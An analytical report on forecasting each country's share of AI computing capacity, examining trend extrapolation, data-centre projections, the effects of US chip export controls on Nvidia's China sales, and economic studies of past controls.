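The forecaster therefore plots the logarithm of each past figure against its date and finds the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical gaps to the points. If the base-10 logarithm rises by 0.4 a year, the annual growth factor g is 10^0.4, or about 2.5. The doubling time in years is log 2 ÷ log g, or about nine months here.

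The fit also gives an interval for the growth rate g, whose width depends on how widely the past points scatter around the line. This interval is usually too narrow for a forecast because it leaves out the chance that the growth rate will change.

After a surge, a country's stock of chips can also grow faster than its yearly additions for several years. Suppose a country with no chips adds 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, 600,000 in the second, 1.5 million in the third and 3.75 million in the fourth. Additions grow 2.5-fold in each of the last two years, but the stock grows 3.1-fold and then 2.7-fold.

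### From growth rates to shares

A country's future share depends on its present share s, its own yearly growth factor a, and the growth factor b of the rest of the world. After T years it is:

share = s × aᵀ ÷ (s × aᵀ + (1 − s) × bᵀ)

For example, suppose a country holds 10 units of compute, the rest of the world holds 90, and the rest of the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. After three years the rest of the world has 1,406 units. The country has 80 units, about 5% of the total, if its compute grew 2.0-fold a year, and 270 units, about 16%, if it grew 3.0-fold.

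Only the ratio of a to b matters, so a forecaster who overestimates both growth factors by the same proportion still gets the share right. The table repeats the calculation for other starting shares, including China's 5% and 14% at the end of 2025 under different definitions.

| Share now | After 3 years at 2.0× a year | At 2.5× | At 3.0× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 16% |
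| 14% | 8% | 14% | 22% |

Over three years, uncertainty about whether a country's compute grows 2.0-fold or 3.0-fold a year matters about as much as uncertainty about whether its starting share is 5% or 14%. The growth rate matters even more over longer periods. After five years at those rates, a country that started at 10% would have between 3.5% and 22%.

National growth rates are rarely known even this well. If an analyst's estimate of a country's stock can be 20% too high or too low in any year, true growth of 2.5-fold could appear as anything from 1.7-fold to 3.75-fold. A consistent error does less harm, because an analyst who misses the same fraction of the chips every year will still get the growth rate right, even though the stock estimates are too low.

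*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and three co-authors, contains data that show how extrapolating a country's growth can mislead. China's share of the performance of the clusters listed rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022. If China had kept outgrowing the rest of the list at the same relative rate, its share would have reached about 65% by March 2025. It was actually around 15%. Pilz and his co-authors were unsure whether the earlier rise was real, since their list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers. The United States also introduced its first chip controls between the 2022 and 2025 figures.

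### The largest AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues fitted their main trend line to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between January 2019 and March 2025. Performance, measured in 16-bit operations per second, grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so each accounted for about half of the growth in logarithmic terms. Each year, power needs doubled and hardware costs rose 1.9-fold.

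To project these trends to 2030, they started from the leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, and multiplied.

| Date | H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (estimate of actual size) | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 2 GW | $50 billion |
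| June 2029 | 8 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| June 2030 | 20 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

The projected growth from March 2025 to June 2026 matches only one year of growth, although the dates are fifteen months apart. Growth of 2.5-fold a year over fifteen months would give about 630,000 H100-equivalents instead of 500,000.

Both projections were too low. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site had reached 760,000 by late May 2026, about 50% above the published projection and 20% above the corrected one. The comparison is approximate because the projection uses 16-bit speeds and Epoch AI normally uses 8-bit ones. Still, the trend was far more accurate than assuming no growth, which would have been too low by a factor of 3.8.

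Power has also exceeded the projection, which doubles every year from 300 MW in March 2025 and reaches about 950 MW by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first that month, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware. The projection also covers cooling and other overheads, and adding the 20% that Epoch AI usually assumes for Amazon brings New Carlisle to roughly 1,240 MW. The 30% gap could be an error in the New Carlisle estimate, since about one in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4.

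The line was too low partly because it combined companies' systems with those of governments and universities. The leading company systems had grown 2.7-fold a year, and the others only 1.9-fold. By 2025 companies owned the largest machines and were likely to build the next ones. Using the companies' growth rate would have given about 690,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026, only 10% below Prometheus.

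The computing capacity of the largest single site has recently grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But this trend is based on less than two years of data and may already be too steep. Extending it from Prometheus gives about 5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, while the largest site Epoch AI expected by then, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million.

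The projection for 2030 is much less certain than the one for 2026. A 9 GW site would need as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce, so Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread training across several sites. In that case, the largest site could stop growing while total compute continued to rise.

A trend line fitted to record-breaking machines also cannot predict each country's share of compute, since a country may own hundreds of smaller machines. The paper forecasts that the United States will keep its lead for at least another six years, but it bases this forecast on American control of the chip supply and the strength of American companies.

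### New compute worldwide

Forecasting a country's share of AI compute requires a growth rate for the rest of the world, so the world total is more useful than the record for one site. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported that the total compute of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

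The underlying sales estimates show the surge. The chips that Epoch AI lists add up to about 91,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 for the last quarter of 2023, a 5.9-fold increase. The 2022 figure is slightly too low because it includes only part of Google's quarter.

A line fitted through both periods is steeper than one that starts in 2024. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, describes Epoch AI's earlier fit to quarterly sales since 2022, which found that they grew 3.3-fold a year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for that rate, so the later estimate of 2.5 is below the interval. Over three years, quarterly additions would grow 36-fold at the earlier rate and 16-fold at the later one, so the choice of starting year can more than double the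 forecast.

Another problem with the longer series is that it includes sales by AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. In the first quarter of that year, they make up about 25% of the recorded compute. Fitting a line to all the recorded sales would count these added sales as growth, which could raise the fitted growth factor by about a tenth, from roughly 3.0 to 3.3.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is now slowing further but can't distinguish it from chance. Any slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but hadn't recorded any sales of them by the end of July. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and argues that accelerating chip production from there would take dramatic economic changes.

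### The Europe 2031 projection

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects how future compute will be divided between regions. It supports a scenario about Europe's place in AI. The project published different versions in May and July 2026, and in both, China's share rises from about 11% to about 15% by 2031.

Europe 2031 took its 15% figure for China's share from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, rather than from a line fitted to Chinese data. According to the May version, that group expected China's share to approach 16% by the end of the decade, with the United States at 84% and almost nothing for anyone else. Europe 2031 rejected that split and gave Europe and the rest of the world a combined 15%, taking almost all of it from the American share. It kept China's share nearly unchanged, without explaining why that part of the model should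 hold when the rest did not.

| Forecast for 2031 | May 2026 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| World | 373 GW | About 370 GW |
| China | About 15% | About 15% |
| Europe | 17.5 GW, just under 5% | Almost 21 GW, just over 5% |
| Rest of the world | About 10% | About 11% |
| United States | About 70% | Just under 70% |

The forecast of the world total hardly changed between May and July, although the reasoning behind it did. In May, the project took the AI Futures Project's latest forecast of 300 GW for 2030 and extended it by a year with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens as it nears a ceiling. In July, Europe 2031 started from that group's older forecast of 435 GW for 2030 and assumed that shortages, mainly of the most advanced chipmaking machines, would slow the annual growth of compute, measured in gigawatts, from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031. Without this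 slowdown, the 30 GW in place at the start of 2026 would exceed 1,500 GW after five years, so the assumption cuts the forecast by about three-quarters.

As a check, the project estimated how much compute the world's stock of these machines could produce. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could supply 390 to 430 GW between 2026 and 2031, enough to meet the forecast. This gives some support to the world total but very little to China's 15%, because Chinese foundries don't have the machines.

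China's compute would have to grow only slightly faster than the rest of the world's for its share to rise from 11% to 15% over five years. With world compute growing from 30 to 370 GW, China's would have to grow about 1.76-fold a year and everyone else's 1.64-fold. If the rest of the world had the same proportional advantage instead, China's share would fall to 8%. Nobody can currently measure Chinese growth precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

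Measuring compute in gigawatts also makes China's share look larger, because Chinese chips use more power for the same amount of computing. Europe 2031 notes that China's present share, counting chips by owner, is about 11.5% in gigawatts but around 5% in H100-equivalents. If the efficiency gap stayed the same, 15% of the gigawatts in 2031 would be about 7% of the H100-equivalents.

### Announced data centres

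For Europe, the project used a database of existing and announced sites and assumed that most of the announced ones would be built. Between the two versions, its forecast for the end of 2026 fell from 2.3 GW to about 2 GW, while its forecast for 2031 rose by a fifth. The whole increase came from France, whose expected 2031 capacity rose from about 4 GW to nearly 8 GW.

Many announced data centres are never finished. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 proposals since 2021 for campuses that would draw over 100 MW. Of those announced between 2021 and 2024, 51% were uncertain, delayed, stalled or cancelled, and only 12% had a first phase running. The institute, which certifies data centres, expects half of all the proposals to be built and half of those to reach their planned power, so it counts 25% of the total planned power. That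 may be a little low, because it leaves out the power from sites that are only partly completed. If those sites reached half their planned power on average, the share would be 37.5%.

If the 25% rate applied to Europe's unbuilt 19 GW, Europe would have less than 7 GW in 2031, or about 2% of the world total instead of 5%. The rate may not apply exactly, because the European database includes sites as small as 10 MW.

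Announcements are an unreliable guide to national shares of future capacity because countries differ in how much they announce, as well as in the fraction they complete. Uptime Institute attributes 80% of the power proposed in 2025 to North America, and only 6% to Latin America and Asia-Pacific combined, including China. If future capacity followed those proposals, China would have less than 6% of it, about half its present share in gigawatts. A more likely explanation for the low figure is that Chinese companies publish fewer of their plans.

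Even a completed building may hold fewer chips than its power supply could support. Export controls or shortages can leave the owner with slower chips, or none. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a revision to the plans for Huawei's Horinger site. The site's projected power rose from 346 to 351 MW, but its projected compute fell from 168,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents because the expected mix of chips had changed.

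Sites under construction are better evidence, though they can also fall behind schedule. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that Horinger has 81,000, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 had reached about 1.2 million by early November.

Lists of announced data centres can also be incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so companies may not yet have announced many of the sites that will open in 2029. A forecaster who adds up today's announcements will leave out such sites, as well as including some that are never built.

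### Where a growth curve is useful

Trend models work best for the world as a whole. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so when a government blocks a sale, the manufacturer can usually find another buyer, and the world total changes very little even though the blocked country's total changes a great deal. Europe 2031 similarly assumes that additional data centres in Europe would take chips from other regions rather than increase the world total.

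Growth curves also work better over short periods, because much of the compute that will start running next year is going into buildings already under construction, and an error in the growth rate has had little time to compound. If a forecaster expects compute to grow 2.5-fold a year and the true rate is 2.2-fold, the forecast is 14% too high after one year and 90% too high after five.

A trend line is also a baseline for judging more elaborate models. A model that includes factories, smuggling routes and government decisions should come closer to the outcome than a line that ignores them. For shares, the simplest baseline assumes that every country grows at the same rate, so the shares stay constant. China would then still have about 11% of the world's gigawatts in 2031, and the forecast of 15% will be more accurate only if the true share is above about 13%.

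## Why growth curves miss changes in rules and in use

A growth curve describes how compute grew under the rules and habits of the period its data cover. If a government then blocks a type of chip, or companies start renting compute they used to buy, the old growth rate may no longer apply. A structural break is a point where the process behind the data changes and a curve fitted to earlier data no longer holds.

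### Adding a break to the trend

The trend model in the previous section had a starting level and a constant growth rate. To allow for a break at time τ, a forecaster adds two terms:

log C(t) = a + b × t + D(t) × (d + e × (t − τ))

The first part is the old line, with level a and slope b. D(t) is 0 before the break and 1 afterwards, d is the size of the sudden jump, and e is the change in slope. With base-10 logarithms, a d of −0.3 means the series drops to about half its old trend, because 10^−0.3 is about 0.5.

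A licence requirement can stop shipments overnight, so chip sales can drop abruptly. A country's total stock of chips usually shows almost no immediate change, because the rule only slows additions to it.

Before the break, D(t) is 0, so the new terms are also 0. A forecaster could set d at 0, −0.3 or −2, and the model would fit the old data equally well. More data from the same period would narrow the interval around b and make the forecast look more certain, but would add no information about the break.

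Even after a rule takes effect, one new data point can't separate d from e. Two can, but only if nothing else changes in the meantime. A forecaster who can't wait needs other evidence, such as what followed earlier rules or how the affected companies are likely to respond.

### Lucas's argument

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that models fitted to past behaviour are unreliable guides to the effects of a new policy. People base their decisions partly on the rules they expect, so when policy changes, their decisions change, and so do the relationships the models were built on. One of his examples was a tax credit for companies that buy equipment, which can produce very different amounts of investment depending on what companies expect. A company that expects the credit to end soon has a reason to buy now, while one that expects a credit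 next year has a reason to wait.

For chips, this means d is not a fixed property of a rule, and the response can begin before τ. Buyers stockpile when they see a rule coming. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the press reported the planned controls on HBM six months before the United States introduced them in December 2024, which gave Huawei time to build a reserve.

Stockpiling also makes a rule's effect hard to measure afterwards. Suppose a company buys 100 chips a quarter, hears of a coming rule, and brings forward half of its purchases for the next two quarters. It buys 200 chips, then 50, then 50. An analyst would see sales fall by 75%, although the company bought the 300 chips it would have bought without the rule.

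Chipmakers respond to export limits by designing chips that fall just under them. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that roughly one million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024. Most were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had designed for China.

Revenue data can hide a rule's effect when a chipmaker responds by selling weaker chips. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a table in its annual report, puts sales to customers with headquarters in China at $12.3 billion in the year to January 2024 and $25.0 billion in the year to January 2025. Sales doubled even though BIS had tightened the rules in October 2023. But the H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed, while the H20 has only 15% of it. If an H20 cost half as much as an H800, doubling revenue would mean selling four times as many chips with 40% less total arithmetic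 capacity.

Christopher Sims, another economist, later replied to Lucas that most policy decisions follow a pattern that people already expect. If so, past data include the typical response. Chip export controls had such a pattern by early 2025, since Nvidia had twice answered a new rule with a new product for China. A forecaster who relied on this pattern would have expected the company to recover from the next rule in the same way.

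### The H20 sales episode

The next rule came on 9 April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China (Nvidia, 2025). This time Nvidia had no slower version to offer. The Decoder quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, as saying, "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply." Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20.

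Fitting a line to the earlier sales shows what a growth curve would have predicted. Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026) lists Nvidia's Chinese revenue for the twelve months ending each quarter. It rose from $10.3 billion in January 2024 to $17.1 billion in January 2025. A line through the logarithms of the five totals from this period gives growth of 62% a year. Consecutive totals share nine months of sales, so the five points contain much less information than they seem to. Leaving out the last total lowers the growth rate to 43%.

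Those totals count sales by billing address. Nvidia later switched to counting them by the headquarters of its direct customers, and the $25.0 billion is counted that way. The table extends that figure at 62% a year and, separately, at 103%, the growth between the last two annual totals by headquarters. The actual sales come from the annual report and from the August 2026 quarterly report by Nvidia (2026).

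| Twelve months to | Forecast at 62% growth | Forecast at 103% growth | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $40.5 billion | $50.9 billion | $19.7 billion |
| July 2026 | $51.5 billion | $72.5 billion | $18.5 billion |

Actual sales were 51% below the lower forecast in the first period and 64% below it in the second. These shortfalls correspond to d values of −0.31 and −0.45 in the break model. The first shortfall was smaller partly because that period includes about ten weeks of sales from before the licence requirement. Even with growth of 43% a year, the forecast for the year to January 2026 would have been $35.8 billion.

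The line was a better estimate of what sales would have been without the rule. Nvidia could not make $2.5 billion of planned H20 shipments in the quarter to April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected to lose another $8 billion in the next quarter. Adding both to the $13.6 billion it sold in that half-year gives $24.1 billion, compared with about $18 billion and $21 billion from the two trend lines. Nvidia had a reason to emphasise its losses, since Huang had long criticised the controls. Some of the orders may also have been stockpiling. Rhodium Group had judged in early 2025 that the United States would probably extend its ban to chips below the threshold, and Chinese buyers could have reached the same conclusion.

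The break is easier to see when sales are counted by customer headquarters than by billing address. Sales by headquarters fell from $9.7 billion in the April quarter to $4.0 billion in the July quarter. By billing address, the twelve-month total for July 2025 was only 6% below the fitted line, and an analyst who followed that series might have concluded that the rule had done very little.

### A reversal that didn't restore sales

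The next table shows Nvidia's sales of Hopper data-centre chips to China and its worldwide data-centre revenue. The figures come mostly from Nvidia's own reports, but the last row comes from Mathur (2026), *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*.

| Quarter to | Hopper sales to China | Data-centre revenue worldwide | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $39.1 billion | Licence requirement for the H20 |
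| July 2025 | None | $41.1 billion | US promises licences |
| October 2025 | About $50 million | $51.2 billion | First H20 licences; Beijing discourages purchases |
| January 2026 | About $10 million | $62.3 billion | US eases its policy on the H200 |
| April 2026 | None | $75.2 billion | First H200 licences |
| July 2026 | Under $0.9 billion | $89.0 billion | Beijing restricts H200 imports |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $107.6 billion | Nvidia stops shipping in November |

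H20 sales did not return to the old trend after Washington's reversal in July 2025, so a forecaster who set d back to zero would have overestimated them. Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast for the October quarter, but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, according to Fortune (2025). It sold about $50 million worth. VectorShift's summary of the earnings call attributes the lack of large orders to geopolitical issues and growing competition within China.

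The condition on Nvidia's estimate was never met, so this doesn't refute the estimate. But a forecast of $2 billion to $5 billion without that condition would have been too high by a factor of 40 to 100. Nvidia reported that by February 2026, the licences granted the previous August had brought in only about $60 million in total.

Lucas's argument helps to explain why a rule's effect continues after the rule is cancelled. Chinese companies had learned that Washington could cut off the H20 at any time, which made a domestic supplier more attractive even at a worse price. Beijing had also begun to discourage purchases. The break model would need separate terms for the American restriction, the American reversal and the Chinese response, but these all came within about six months, too close together for quarterly data to separate them.

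Nvidia's sales by customer headquarters are a misleading measure of the later recovery in China. Sales to customers headquartered there rose to $7.9 billion in the July 2026 quarter, twice the figure of a year earlier, but Hopper shipments to China were less than $0.9 billion. At least $7 billion therefore came from something other than Hopper shipments to China. Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and server makers, and the products they buy may go to other countries. Fitting a line to this series could produce a forecast of a strong return of AI chips to China that the shipments don't support.

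### When companies rent instead of buying

Growth curves also miss changes in who uses the chips. Suppose Chinese companies own 1.8 million H100-equivalents throughout a year, while the compute they rent in Malaysia rises from 400,000 to 1 million. Their total use grows by 27%, from 2.2 million to 2.8 million, but a count by ownership would show no growth, and a count by location would show an extra 600,000 in Malaysia.

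Demand seems to have fallen in China in the mid-2020s as it rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to sell compute to Chinese customers (National Law Review). An analyst who fitted a separate curve to each country would see Malaysia as a fast-growing AI power and China as a stagnating one, even though both curves would partly reflect the same Chinese demand.

Not every apparent boom in the region comes from Chinese companies. Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore rose from $12.4 billion in the year to July 2024 to $33.2 billion in the year to July 2025. Another year of the same growth would have taken it to about $89 billion. But Nvidia said in its filing that these products were "almost always shipped elsewhere" (Fortune, 2025). American customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre compute revenue billed to Singapore in the July 2025 quarter. Nvidia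 stopped reporting a separate figure for Singapore when it changed its accounting basis later that year.

Sales records can also miss the chips used to train a particular model. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The patterns might be the same whether a developer used smuggled chips in China or rented chips abroad, so they don't show on their own that anyone broke the law.

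The November 2026 rule on remote access could cause a sudden drop in Chinese companies' use of AI chips without changing where the chips are or who owns them. ChinaTalk's median estimate was that rented chips supplied about 1 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. If every rental ended when the grace period for existing customers expires in February 2027, and nothing replaced them, Chinese use would fall by more than a third from that level.

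The real fall should be smaller, because the rule has exemptions and some operators may obtain licences. Still, Tencent's president said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". A BIS warning in May 2025 had suggested that the United States might act. According to Mondaq, BIS warned that supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms raised a red flag for possible military use. A curve fitted to the growth of rentals would not have reflected that warning.

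### From training to running models

How many chips of one type it takes to match another depends on what their owners use them for. During training, a chip reads numbers from memory and reuses them in many calculations, so arithmetic speed is usually the main limit. When a model answers a user, it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the relevant parts of the model from memory again, so memory bandwidth often matters more.

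For example, suppose the chip must read 100 gigabytes for every token. An H200 can read 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens per second for one user. A B300 can read 8,000 and produce at most 80, which makes it 1.7 times as fast for this task, regardless of how much arithmetic it can do. When a company serves many users at once, the chip can use each read for many of them, and arithmetic becomes important again.

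The B300's speed advantage over the H200 depends on the number format. It is about 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit operations, the basis of the H100-equivalent. BIS's unit, TPP, uses the format that gives a chip its highest score, which for the B300 is 4-bit. Nvidia rates the fastest version of the B300 at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Multiplying 15,000 by the bit length, four, gives 60,000 TPP, or 3.8 times the H200's 15,800.

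Suppose China receives 400,000 H200s in a year and the rest of the world receives 1 million B300s. China's share of the new compute could then be any of these:

| Measure | One B300 in H200s | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 3.8 | 10% |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.5 | 14% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 | 19% |
| Number of chips | 1 | 29% |

A gradual change in use would have a smaller effect than the gap between these rows. If bandwidth limited 20% of an H200's working time and 8-bit arithmetic limited the rest, China's share would be 15%. Raising the 20% to 60% would increase the share to 17% without any additional chips being shipped. That increase is comparable to the one Europe 2031 projects over five years.

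The measures also improve at different rates. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 years. At those rates, a buyer restricted to three-year-old chips would be behind by a factor of 4.3 in 16-bit speed but only 1.9 in memory bandwidth.

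A rule change can look much larger for training than for running models. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a recent US policy change reduced the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. These ratios fit a comparison of the B300 with the H20 before the change and with the H200 after it. In memory bandwidth, moving from the H20 to the H200 would narrow the gap only from 2-fold to 1.7-fold, because the H20 already had fast memory.

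Companies also assign different chips to different work. Blablová and Rahman note that ByteDance and Tencent planned to keep their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's to run models. As running models takes up a larger share of the work, Huawei's chips can meet more of China's needs, and past purchases of Nvidia chips become a worse guide to future demand.

### The target of the controls changes too

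The United States has repeatedly changed what it restricts, and each change requires different data. This makes these problems hard to solve by tracking whatever the current rule restricts.

| Date | Target of the rule | Data needed to forecast its effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Fast chips with fast links | Speed of each chip and its links |
| October 2023 | Chips with high performance for their area | Chip area as well as speed |
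| January 2025 | Total capacity in dozens of countries | Each country's installed compute |
| January 2026 | Volume of H200 sales to China | Sales of the same chip in the United States |
| June 2026 | Foreign access to two AI models | Nationality of the models' users |
| November 2026 | Compute rented to Chinese companies | Cloud companies' customer lists |

The January 2025 country limits applied to a middle tier that included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). A company from one of these countries with a special certification could gain access to more than six times the capacity otherwise authorised for its entire country. The forecast for Poland could therefore have depended on whether one Polish company passed a compliance review, which a growth curve would not include.

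The US Commerce Department's June 2026 measure restricted access to AI models, not chips. It required Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access although their own compute hadn't changed. They now have a reason to want more chips at home, which could change how national compute grows. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries could train their own frontier models, but consider control over running models more realistic.

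The latest rule may not last. In February 2025, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the country limits "seem to have survived into the Trump era". This was reasonable at the time, because the new president had revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day but left the chip rule in place. But companies still had three months before they had to comply, and BIS dropped the rule just before the deadline. A forecaster who had adjusted each middle-tier country's growth curve towards its limit would have added a break in the trend that never occurred.

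A few weeks after the same rule was published, Rhodium Group expected the new administration to revise it, partly because the limits "defy market logic in some cases". Together with its warning about chips below the threshold, Rhodium Group made two good forecasts within months. It gave no probability for either, and it did not predict that Washington would reverse its H20 decision so soon. The two successes are also easier to pick out in hindsight. But they show that asking who would want to change a rule, and why, can provide information that is missing from the sales data.

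### The record of the world total

Defenders of growth curves can point out that the worldwide trend continued despite all these rules. Epoch AI found that the compute of newly sold chips kept growing about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 onwards. Nvidia's revenue provides a separate test. Its worldwide data-centre revenue had grown 73% in the year to the April 2025 quarter. At that rate, it would have reached $89 billion in the October 2026 quarter, but it reached $107.6 billion, 21% more.

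The H20 restriction slowed growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which rose only 5% in the July 2025 quarter, compared with 18% to 25% in each of the next five quarters. Adding back the H20 sales that Nvidia said it had lost in the April and July quarters would raise the July figure to 18%. The world total returned to rapid growth within one quarter.

The H20 only partly fits the usual explanation that the manufacturer finds other buyers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments, and in the next quarter it gained only $180 million from selling some of that inventory outside China. Chips already made for one market may be hard to sell in another, but a manufacturer can redirect its future production more easily.

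The steady total also doesn't show each country's share. Hopper sales to China made up 12% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the April 2025 quarter, none in the next, and 2% in the October 2026 quarter. Nvidia then forecast that its total revenue would rise 12% to $130 billion in the following quarter, assuming no data-centre compute revenue from China.

The rules haven't really tested the world trend either. Those that BIS enforced kept chips from particular buyers but left Nvidia free to sell to others, and BIS never enforced the one that would have required licences worldwide. A limit on production, or a war that closed Taiwan's factories, would be a different kind of break, and we can't estimate its size from the sales data since 2022 because they include no such event.

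## Studies of what past controls caused

When a government announces a new export control, there are no sales figures yet to show its effect, so a forecaster has to use estimates from earlier controls. The effect of a control is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, which economists call the counterfactual. For example, there is no way to count how many AI chips Chinese companies would have bought in 2023 without the October 2022 rule.

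Researchers can estimate what would have happened without an export control by extending the trend from before it. Economists usually prefer to use a comparison group of companies or products that faced the same conditions but not the export control.

### Event studies and difference-in-differences

An event study measures what changes in a short window around an announcement. Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1.2% when the stock market rises 1%. In the days after the US government restricts one of the company's customers, the market rises 2%, so the shares should rise 2.4%. If they fall 0.1% instead, the difference of −2.5% is the abnormal return, which the analyst attributes to the announcement. This works only if investors didn't expect the news and nothing else happened to the company that week.

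Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose Chinese purchases of a controlled product fall from 100 to 90 units in a year, while purchases of a similar uncontrolled product rise from 100 to 120. A before-and-after comparison shows a loss of 10 units. But if purchases of the controlled product would also have risen to 120 without the control, the control reduced them by 30 units, or 25%.

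The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the control, which analysts check by comparing their trends in earlier years. It also assumes that the control didn't affect the comparison group. If half of the uncontrolled product's growth came from buyers who could no longer get the controlled one, the controlled product would have reached 110 units without the control, and the true loss was 20 units instead of 30.

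### American suppliers and Chinese customers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) used both methods. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two related lists, and matched these to a database of companies' suppliers and customers. The event study covered 250 events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 American suppliers. In the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares lost 2.5% relative to their expected return, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total.

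The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to American companies in the same industry and of similar size that exported to unlisted Chinese customers. These estimates may be slightly too large, because the main sample leaves out 17 cases in which the customer's first listing wasn't the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. Including them gives similar but noisier results.

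The suppliers also withdrew further than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers who weren't on any list, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. A forecaster who reads only the text of a rule could therefore underestimate its first effects. Over the next three years, the suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in allied countries. Nvidia's worldwide sales were growing quickly again within a quarter after it lost the H20 market in 2025, but most of the companies in the Fed sample didn't have other buyers waiting.

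Listed Chinese companies replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed, but the evidence on revenue suggests that many of the new suppliers weren't as good. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but had no significant effect on solvency. The paper concludes that listing shrinks companies without putting them out of business.

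The conclusion about survival is weaker than the one about size. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed companies had enough financial data to be included. A company needed at least three years of data after its listing, so the sample would have missed one that collapsed within two years. The 58% could also be too high, because the data don't show whether a listed company moved business to a new affiliate that wasn't on the list.

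### Trade in chips and chipmaking tools

Entity List studies cover restrictions on named buyers. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's research centre, provides the most detailed evidence on rules that restrict a product for the whole of China. It studies four American rules from 2020 to 2023, using monthly exports of 32 semiconductor products from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies. Its triple-difference method compares exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and of uncontrolled products to China. A worldwide slump in chip sales, for example, would reduce exports to every country, so the method wouldn't count it as an effect of the controls.

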